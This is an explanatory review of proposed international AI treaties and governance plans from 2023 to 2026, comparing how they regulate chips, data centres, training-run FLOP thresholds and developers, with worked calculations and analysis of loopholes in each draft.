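# How proposed AI treaties combine rules on chips, facilities, training runs and developers, 2023 to 2026

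## The four things an AI agreement can regulate, and why drafts combine them

Proposed AI treaties would commit states to limiting how companies and governments build the most capable AI systems, and to checking one another's compliance. Researchers, campaign groups, lawyers and AI companies published several between 2023 and 2026, alongside looser governance plans. One of the earliest, a 2023 draft treaty, centred on a compute cap, meaning a ban on training runs above a stated amount of computation. Most later proposals combine rules on chips, the facilities that house them, the training runs they carry out and the organisations behind those runs. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

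Most drafts start from computing power, or compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because export controls and licences can keep advanced chips away from a buyer. And it is quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they would prefer to limit models by their capabilities. They use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it.

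The proposals cite four main risks. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and nobody can correct or stop it. The second is a race, in which each state or company continues because a rival would overtake it if it stopped. The third is misuse, in which criminals or terrorists use AI for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The fourth is spread to states outside the agreement, which could continue work that its members have given up. Some proposals add mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands. The proposals give these risks different weight, which explains much of what each one regulates. Scher and colleagues mainly fear losing control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), though they argue that a halt would reduce the other risks too.

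The documents also differ in how much they would commit anyone to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, institutions that enforce them, and technical mechanisms for checking compliance. A treaty draft sets these out in numbered articles that a government could in principle sign. The MIRI draft is one example, although it describes its thresholds as best guesses and leaves many details to future annexes. A governance plan describes rules or institutions without putting them into treaty language. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is a plan for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It argues that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

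A statement of principles is looser still, because the signatories endorse aims or make promises, usually without thresholds or penalties. In September 2026, six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments.

Governments have so far kept to looser arrangements. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the international proposals were at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, but wrote that the situation required practical solutions. States have signed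 at least one AI treaty. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported in July 2026 that twenty-nine countries had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai, but that agreement does not put any of the drafts into force.

### Chips, facilities, training runs and developers

The smallest regulated object is the chip, a processor specialised for AI work. The typical rule is a chip registry, which records which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Under the MIRI draft, each state would file a register of its larger clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. The inventory would be large, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's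 stock has passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

A facility is a site where chips work together, usually a data centre. The typical rule for facilities is a declaration, in which the state or the operator reports where large groups of chips are and how many each site holds. The MIRI draft would require a declaration for any site with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about a millionth of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimated that the largest site held 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and found that the record had been doubling every seven months. Chip registries overlap with facility declarations, but a registry also records where a chip goes when somebody moves it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking both chips and facilities, and expect chip tracking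 to be more reliable.

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The term includes post-training, the further training of a model after its first large run. A training licence is permission a developer must obtain before starting a run above some threshold. In the MIRI draft, on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve such a run in writing.

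The developer is the organisation that builds the model. Developer obligations include audits, security rules, incident reports and liability for harm. The White House accord is a voluntary example. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls.

A rule on chips is usually not also a rule on developers, because chip owners and developers are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that the vast majority of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A registry entry for a chip that trains Anthropic's models would therefore usually name Amazon or Google, while an audit duty would fall on Anthropic.

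### FLOP and H100-equivalents

Thresholds come in two units, and it is easy to confuse them. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic steps in a whole training run. It is a total, like the distance of a journey. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed: the rate at which one Nvidia H100 chip works, which is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format. Rules on training runs normally use FLOP, and rules on facilities normally use some measure of speed. A simple formula connects them:

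training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Suppose a company wants to do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) on 1,000 H100s, working in 16-bit format at 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips perform 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 operations a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, the run would take about 25 million seconds, or 293 days. With 10,000 chips at the same utilisation, it would take 29 days.

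Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times as much as the invented run. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the invented run, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require a licence from that point. Four of the eight set outright prohibitions, at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

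Larger facilities can also cross a fixed FLOP threshold sooner. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs in a month. At that rate, it could match the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about a day and a half.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, which can change these sums by a factor of two, so any claim about how long a run takes needs to state the number format. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit format, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed where a chip supports it, while the MIRI draft starts from the 16-bit figure. The draft also expresses the unit as speed multiplied by the length of the numbers, which gives almost the same result for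 an H100 in either format (989 × 16 against 1,979 × 8). For the FLOP total, it uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw count of operations, so a developer could not get under a threshold merely by switching to shorter numbers.

### How one layer supports another

A layer is the set of rules in one proposal that apply to the same regulated object. Drafts combine layers because a rule in one can make up for a weakness in another by physically slowing a violation, making it visible, or covering a risk that the other rule misses.

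A group with very few chips can still reach any FLOP total if it waits long enough, so a compute cap works much better with a limit on the speed of unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 H100-equivalents partly for this reason. They calculate that 16 H100s, running in 8-bit format at 50 per cent utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts in their draft, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the prohibition starts. Both times double in 16-bit format. Even at the faster 8-bit rate, the same 16 chips would take about a thousand years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

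A two-year run would be long but possible, and the paper calls it only "somewhat impractical". A violator could also try to link several small clusters. The draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they share a fast enough connection or if someone networks them to work together.

Better algorithms are harder to guard against. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a result that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a ninth as much, and the 16 chips could reach it in 81 days. The speed limit therefore delays training by less each year, unless something also slows algorithmic progress or regulators keep lowering the limit.

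Visibility matters because outsiders cannot observe a FLOP total. Scher and Thiergart describe how chip and facility rules address this. Inspectors first locate the computing hardware, then exclude sites too small for a large run and check that the remaining sites are not doing one. The licence rule therefore depends on the declarations, which in turn depend on someone being able to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a registry follows every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can be diverted afterwards. If that search fails, inspectors see only the computing that each party chooses to show them.

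Satellites would probably miss the hypothetical company. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find facilities down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The company has only 1,000 chips, but it could cross a 10²⁵ threshold with them in under ten months. Finding a company that small would depend mostly on sales records, chip registries and whistleblowers.

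A compute cap can't address some risks, even if it is well enforced. Ansari lists distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), fine-tuning, and training spread across reporting boundaries as ways to get around a threshold. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, limits on new training won't restrict its use, and governments would need more invasive controls on how people run it. Their draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could raise capabilities without any run exceeding the cap. Developer obligations can cover some of these risks. An audit duty applies to the organisation, so it can cover a model regardless of the size of its last training run, as well as matters such as security against theft, which FLOP counts don't measure.

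Audits are limited too, because they cover only developers the authorities know about and rely on records those developers keep. Ansari finds that compute rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A secret state project would not report itself, but it would still need chips, and a registry that tracks chips from the factory might show that some were missing.

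## The first drafts in 2023

The 2023 proposals had different starting points. One researcher started with chips, a group of governance scholars with national regulators, and another group with a single international laboratory. A draft treaty published that November started with training runs. Three of the four proposals set a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for training runs, but one would have required a licence at that size and the other two would have imposed a ban.

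### Checking training rules by inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how a government could check whether a company or another state was following agreed rules on training. Knowing where the data centres are is not enough to check this, because harmful and useful models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compared this with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, run for longer in a different arrangement, material for bombs. The design sets no limit of its own, but it could be used to check compliance with a rule on total FLOP, the kind of training data or the finished model's test scores.

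The checks begin on the chip. Its firmware, the control software built into it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's parameters then in memory. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load harmless parameters just before a copy was due. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would record a hash, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce.

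The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing its data, its settings and a series of saved checkpoints. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, they would ask for the transcript of the run that produced it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they would repeat only short stretches between neighbouring checkpoints and check whether the parameters came out nearly the same. A transcript that passed would show how much computation the run had used and what data had gone into it. Inspectors would do this on an isolated cluster that both sides trusted, to keep the developer's data secret.

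A developer could evade all of these checks by training on chips the inspectors didn't know about. Shavit therefore added a chip registry that a group of governments would run. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the scale needed for efficient training, so the group could count chips as they left the factory and track each one to its owner.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, only enough to find one that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence of such a run with probability q. The number of inspections needed to find at least one such chip with probability p is then

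inspections = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip recorded a copy. Shavit estimates that training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy about 82 H100s at full speed for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s and each records a copy every ten days on average, q is a little under 0.08 per cent. Catching the run with 90 per cent probability then requires inspecting about 3,000 chips a year, or 3 per cent of the owner's chips.

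Larger training runs require far fewer inspections. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would have to examine 24 per cent of the same stock every year, while for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP they would need to examine only 60 chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. That estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By Epoch AI's count, the real stock has since passed half of that total speed.

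These figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold. A copy made before a run crosses the threshold does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would therefore have to search for runs of half that size and pay for the extra inspections.

The larger difficulty was forgery, because other researchers had already broken an earlier method for checking training transcripts, and Shavit left a secure replacement as an open problem. There was also no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme. Inspectors could then check only the chips that owners had agreed to have monitored, and a violator would use the others. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 were also hard to cover, because many lacked the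 necessary security features and governments might not be able to find them.

### Certifying governments through trade

Shavit's inspectors would examine individual chips, while the International AI Organization proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would assess governments. The organization would set minimum standards and certify each state whose laws met them and whose regulator could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the companies.

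Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines but leaves punishment to other states. For example, if the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. Under the AI proposal, certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states.

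Trager and colleagues added an option to make enforcing these trade rules a condition of certification. Members of an agreement usually prefer to let others punish violators. Under this option, a state that failed to enforce the trade rules would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. The option also makes the agreement more fragile. Trager and colleagues conceded that if a few important markets left, others might follow until only a weaker agreement remained, or none.

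The proposal sketches what certified states would have to regulate, covering training runs, developers and facilities but not chips. Developers would need a licence to train models above a threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to tell the regulator beforehand what data and hardware they planned to use, and the regulator would check that the run had taken place on that hardware. The proposal cites Shavit's design for this check. Companies that train large models would also need a licence for the organisation, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 chips, would need a licence too, and their operators could not sell computing time to an unlicensed company or for an unlicensed project.

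The example thresholds leave a gap. A data centre with just under 1,000 H100s would need no licence, yet at 40 per cent utilisation it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The developer would be breaking the law, but the operator would have no duty to detect this. Trager and colleagues saw part of this problem and suggested that regulators might define data centres by total computing speed rather than number of chips, and take account of separate sites that work together.

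One reason to leave inspection to national regulators is that international inspectors who know enough to judge a frontier model may also learn how to build one. States suspect that some members of the IAEA used it to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, the most advanced companies would open their systems only to their own government. Other states would have to trust that government's regulator, which has most reason to be lenient with its own national champions. The organisation would audit the regulator's rules and its capacity to enforce them, which is less direct than testing the models.

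Trager and colleagues cited the records of two existing bodies in support. The number of civil aviation accidents a year fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the aviation agency, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years, so the fall doesn't show how much the agency achieved. A similar body for money laundering reported that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This shows that such bodies can change national law, but, as the paper acknowledges, it is much harder to tell whether there is less money laundering.

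The proposal leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because private companies built most leading models and arms control is slow and often fails. A military project could therefore exceed any threshold without a licence. The proposal also makes chip tracking, which might reveal such a project, optional.

### One laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed a consortium that would run the only facility in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but one they quote is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

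Hausenloy and colleagues argued for a monopoly because they thought audits, which examine a model after a developer has built it, came too late for systems whose abilities might grow quickly during training. Someone would have to watch the training itself and be ready to stop it. They concluded that this required one tightly controlled site and a halt to all comparable work outside it.

To enforce the halt, each member state would require cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power) on its territory to prevent training runs above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. It also describes two thresholds. Runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold", for which it gives no number, would face national oversight, reporting and regular audits. States would ban runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default.

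Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that providers already track the size of training runs, so domestic enforcement would need no new monitoring. That is too optimistic for a company such as Google, which trains its own models in its own data centres and would have to police itself. A state with its own chips would have no provider to track its training runs. The paper also proposes chip rules for the longer term, including a chip registry and export controls on AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. The export controls would apply to states outside the agreement and to members that broke it.

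Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to rebuild them in forms that people could understand and keep within limits. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff would work in separate compartments on a network cut off from the internet, under secrecy rules backed by prison sentences. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with results from narrow scientific systems, such as medical discoveries.

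A monopoly does not by itself make the work safer. An international laboratory could not control a very capable system if nobody knows how, and security that prevents theft might not contain such a system. The real safeguard is the promise to stop when safety has not been proven. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted there was little empirical evidence for the safer designs the plan relies on. They also saw that the research could backfire. If a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, it might be used to make the largest existing models far more capable.

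The paper leaves political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcing the ban to others. Its route to a treaty starts with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, which would later become the basis of an international ban. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, combines MAGIC with a global compute cap. The cap would let the laboratory work on controlling powerful systems without competition.

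### A treaty blueprint and an open letter

Tolga Bilge's blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) also dates from 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, cites it together with MAGIC and the certification scheme.

An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called on governments to negotiate a treaty and suggested its core components. States would enforce limits on the computation used to train any model and lower them as algorithms improved. They would set up a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and a commission to monitor compliance. The treaty would also provide access to safe models through APIs, which let other software use a model without having a copy of it. The signatories hoped this access would weaken the incentive to race.

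The letter gives no figure for the thresholds and does not make clear whether training above them would be banned or would require a licence. One reader asked online whether "threshold" meant a maximum, and another replied that this was their interpretation too. A treaty would need to be clear on this point, because it determines whether a company could continue training larger models with permission or would have to stop.

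### The compute-cap treaty, article by article

In November 2023, Miotti and Wasil wrote their cap into a fourteen-article "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". In the preamble, they compare the risks of AI with nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics. They attribute the AI risks to uncontrolled systems and human misuse, and argue that races between countries and between companies make both more likely.

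Article I defines human-level AI, which the draft equates with AGI, as AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds that level in most or all domains. It also defines "advanced hardware" as chips that developers can use to build systems above the lower of the treaty's two thresholds, and a FLOP as a single-precision (32-bit) operation.

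Under Article II, which contains the main obligations, each state would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike the certification scheme, the ban covers military as well as civilian systems. For systems between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers and users would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards. The draft's examples include information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits, but each state would choose its own list.

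The same article also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, whatever their FLOP count. This covers dangerous systems that better algorithms could produce from training runs below the cap. But the draft gives no test for human-level AI and assigns nobody to apply one. Trager and colleagues noted in the same year that a leading system had already scored well on the American bar exam, although another researcher disputed the result. One state could have argued that the ban already applied to such a system, while another argued that human-level AI was years away.

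States would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China both have leading AI developers and a veto on the Council. Before this draft appeared, Trager and colleagues had criticised such plans, arguing that referrals to the Council are highly politicised and that AI develops too quickly for them.

Under Article III, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Under Article X, an annual conference would discuss both thresholds, and Article VI would make a future agency responsible for adjusting them. The draft does not specify whose decision would prevail or how the conference would vote. If the parties could not agree on a lower figure, the old one would stay in place while algorithms improved.

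Article IV requires each state to prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly. A state would have to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the cap, and that it could halt the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by shutting off API access. Few other parts of the draft require a state to demonstrate anything in practice. To stop a run in time, a state would need to know the FLOP count during the run, but the draft does not require developers or data centres to report it.

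Article V covers monitoring. Each state would report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. The parties would accept that reporting must allow for thorough checks at declared sites and for the discovery of secret ones. They would promise to negotiate a procedure for independent evaluators but would not grant anyone a right to enter, so inspections could not begin when the treaty took effect.

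Article VI leaves the agency itself to later negotiation as well. Its main job would be to verify compliance, and it would also study how to control very powerful systems. It could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Unlike MAGIC, the agency would not be exempt from the cap, so its researchers would apparently have to study control in smaller systems and then judge whether their findings held for the larger, banned ones.

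In Articles VII to IX, states mostly promise to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, open a hotline between their leaders and negotiate in good faith to end any AI arms race. Article VIII has more substance, because it would oblige developers to share evidence of dangerous capabilities and suspected violations, and states to protect whistleblowers. Article I undermines that protection by defining a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the work is going on or to a trusted international agency. The definition does not cover someone who tells another government or a newspaper. To be protected, an engineer on a secret government project would have to report it to the government running it or to an agency that might not exist yet.

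Article XI of the treaty leaves states free to adopt further rules based on other measures, such as test scores. Under Article XII, states would settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. Under Article XIII, the treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state had an AI industry. A member could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. Article XIV makes the texts in six languages equally authoritative.

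### Where the wording fails

The reporting duty in Article V depends on the phrase "large concentrations", which has no numerical threshold. The definition of advanced hardware does not narrow the duty. A single H100 working in 16-bit format at 40 per cent utilisation reaches 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, so almost any data-centre chip counts as advanced.

A government could reasonably take the reporting threshold to mean 10,000 chips, roughly the size that satellites can reliably detect. A site with 9,000 H100s would go unreported, although it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. To catch a run of that size spread over a year, states would have to report clusters of about 80 H100s. Scher and colleagues later set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

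The definition of FLOP is a worse problem. Read literally, the draft counts only 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train in 16-bit or shorter formats. A developer who did nearly all the arithmetic in 16-bit format would have a treaty total close to zero and reach neither threshold. A court or an agency might instead count two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation. The cap would then be 2 × 10²⁴ operations for 16-bit training and 4 × 10²⁴ for 8-bit training. Scher and colleagues avoided the problem by also counting raw operations.

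The draft is also vague about which computation counts toward its thresholds. They depend on the computation "required to develop" a system, which might mean the amount the developer used or the least anyone would have needed. The gap between these amounts grows as algorithms improve. The draft doesn't explain whether post-training counts, or whether a company that adapts another company's model must include the FLOP of the original run.

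Possession was also an issue, because several models had already passed the cap when the draft appeared. PaLM, at 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was two and a half times over it, and would still have exceeded it if its operations had counted as half. GPT-4's compute can be roughly estimated from Lee's figure of about a day and a half of training at the largest data centre of December 2025. In that time, even the largest site six months earlier, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, would have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. GPT-4 was therefore probably at least ten times over the limit.

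The draft has no exemption for existing models and no transition period. A state that ratified it would have had to make Google give up PaLM and OpenAI give up GPT-4, and to stop everyone on its territory from using them. That would be a much larger step than halting new training, and although a government might choose to take it, the preamble gives no indication of it. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, were under the cap, at 3.14 × 10²³ and 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Both were hundreds of times above the Danger Threshold, so their developers and users would have had to meet the safeguards.

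A ban on possession is also much harder to verify than a ban on training, because a trained model is a file. Shavit pointed out that people can copy the file without detection and run it on consumer hardware, and therefore excluded this problem from the monitoring design. Reports on large clusters would reveal little about who had kept a copy.

### The risks and the missing layers

The 2023 proposals overlap more in the risks they address than in the rules they propose. Shavit was mainly concerned with criminals using AI for cyberattacks and with rivals who cut corners on testing because they cannot see what the others are doing. Trager and colleagues listed the widest range of risks, from biased algorithms to threats to public safety and possibly human extinction, and they worried about states competing to offer the laxest regulation. Hausenloy and colleagues concentrated on systems that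 escape control. They acknowledged the misuse of weaker models but left it aside because they thought human oversight could largely contain it. *Urging an International AI Treaty* listed misuse, systemic risks and loss of control.

The table shows what each proposal would regulate.

| Proposal | Chips | Facilities | Training runs | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Registry, activity records, inspections | No declaration or licence | Checks on rules that others set | Record-keeping only |
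| Trager and colleagues | Export controls and a registry, both optional | Licence, for example above 1,000 chips | Licence, for example above 10²⁴ FLOP | Licences and liability |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Registry and export controls | One authorised laboratory | Ban elsewhere above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audits and reporting above a threshold with no number |
| *Urging an International AI Treaty* | None | None | Threshold with no number | None |
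| Compute-cap treaty | None | Reports on "large concentrations" | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP, duty to share evidence of danger |

The compute-cap treaty has the most detailed rules on training runs but nothing to stop chips from reaching states that do not join. The certification scheme and MAGIC both provide for export controls, which would put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. Under the compute-cap treaty, a company that wanted to train above the cap could move with its hardware to a country that had not signed. The treaty's ban on "transfer" would not prevent this, because it covers AI systems, not chips.

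The lack of a chip registry also weakens the treaty among its own members, because governments would report their own hardware and nobody would have an independent count to check the reports against. The preamble supports research into monitoring hardware, but no article requires states to record who buys chips.

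## Plans built on licences and audits, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 compute-cap treaty would have banned every training run above a fixed size. Three plans from the next two years would let developers train much larger models if their precautions satisfied a regulator. Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024) wrote the earliest, *A Narrow Path*, for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty was introduced in a magazine article in late 2024, and the full paper followed in March 2025, the same month as Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

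To compare these plans, suppose an American company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ FLOP. It rents 30,000 H100s from a cloud provider, and at 40 per cent utilisation the run takes about 98 days. The run uses a hundred times as much compute as the 2023 treaty's cap allows, but only a fifth as much as Grok 4's training run.

### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the Safety phase, countries would pass laws and create institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the Stability phase, they would add international bodies to keep rivalry between states from destroying those laws. The Flourishing phase covers research on how to measure intelligence and how to build very useful AI that stays under human control.

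In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti said superintelligence would likely arrive in 3 to 15 years if nobody prevented it. The plan's 20-year target served partly as a test of whether each measure would last that long. It also allowed for how slowly governments build institutions.

ControlAI set numerical thresholds for the licences in a 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence if its capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about that of 100 H100s. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence stating the application's purpose and sector. In the United States, an independent agency would grant the licences. The president would nominate the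 agency's commissioners from both parties, and fees from the companies could fund it. ControlAI's British version has the same thresholds but would have the UK's existing AI Security Institute grant the licences.

The training and compute thresholds fit together better than those in the 2023 certification scheme. A site just under 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need about eight years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at 40 per cent utilisation.

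The hypothetical company would need a licence from the regulator to train its model, since its run is ten times over the threshold. It would have to submit detailed plans for managing the model's risks, including how it would shut the model down. Its cloud provider, at about 300 times the compute threshold, would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. Even if the company got its licence, an AI Security Board could later order it to shut the model down.

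Four prohibitions would apply regardless of FLOP count. Three would bar AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping the environment their developers set for them, or improving other AI systems. The fourth would bar anyone from developing a system without a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its risks are acceptable. The British version states this last rule correctly, but the American brief is misworded and, read literally, allows a system only if nobody can make a safety case for it.

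The ban on AI improving AI might alone stop the run, because developers now normally use existing models to write training code and to produce or grade training data. When ControlAI published the plan, one reader objected online that a strong version of this rule would be too unpopular to pass and a weak version would be useless. A member of the team replied that the rule covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by human programmers. The reader answered that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. That seems right, so the definition exempts ordinary software but hardly loosens the rule for a model developer.

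Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, which rules on large data centres do little to slow. Miotti's partial answer, in the Future of Life Institute interview, was that regulators would compare AI systems with human remote workers and treat any system that did better as if it had crossed a compute threshold. This could catch a capable model from a small training run, but only if somebody tested it. A developer below 10²⁵ FLOP would have no licence, and the regulator might not know the model existed.

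The plan would also limit the total computing speed of each data centre, so that its chips would need longer to complete a forbidden training run. Arms-control experts call the time needed "breakout time". In nuclear policy, it is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb after deciding to break the rules.

Miotti described the limit only as fairly high. If it were 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the capacity of about 10,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly eight years at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors would have that long to notice, unless the violator smuggled in more chips or spread the run over several sites. Miotti acknowledged that a violator might use several sites, but thought slow connections between them would make this inefficient and that sanctions would deter it.

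An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that each country enforced its licences. A joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do research too advanced for private companies, much as MAGIC would have done. Its members would share any results that proved safe. Private developers would therefore need a licence and also face a limit on how advanced their work could be. ControlAI's briefs, which cover national regulators, do not give a FLOP figure for that limit.

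### Keep the Future Human

*How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Aguirre's essay that contains the plan, separates AI that states should prohibit, including superintelligence, from AI that they should manage. Rival states would have to verify each other's compliance with the ban on superintelligence, so Aguirre wants its limits to be as hard and unambiguous as possible. AGI, which the plan defines as a system combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, is harder to define. States would manage it through licences and legal liability.

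The plan would cap the total computation behind any model output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the top speed of about 100,000 H100s. In March 2025, no one had trained a model with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's training later used half that amount. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would exceed the cap about five months after Grok 4.

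The 2023 treaty was vague about which computation counted, but Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* specify that the total includes data preparation, the main training run and any fine-tuning. If a developer trains on another model's outputs, that model's training counts too. Failed attempts that people discarded do not count. The hypothetical company's total might therefore be well above 10²⁶ FLOP. Training data from one model the size of Grok 4 would bring it to 6 × 10²⁶, which is still legal, but data from two such models would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁷ and make the new model illegal.

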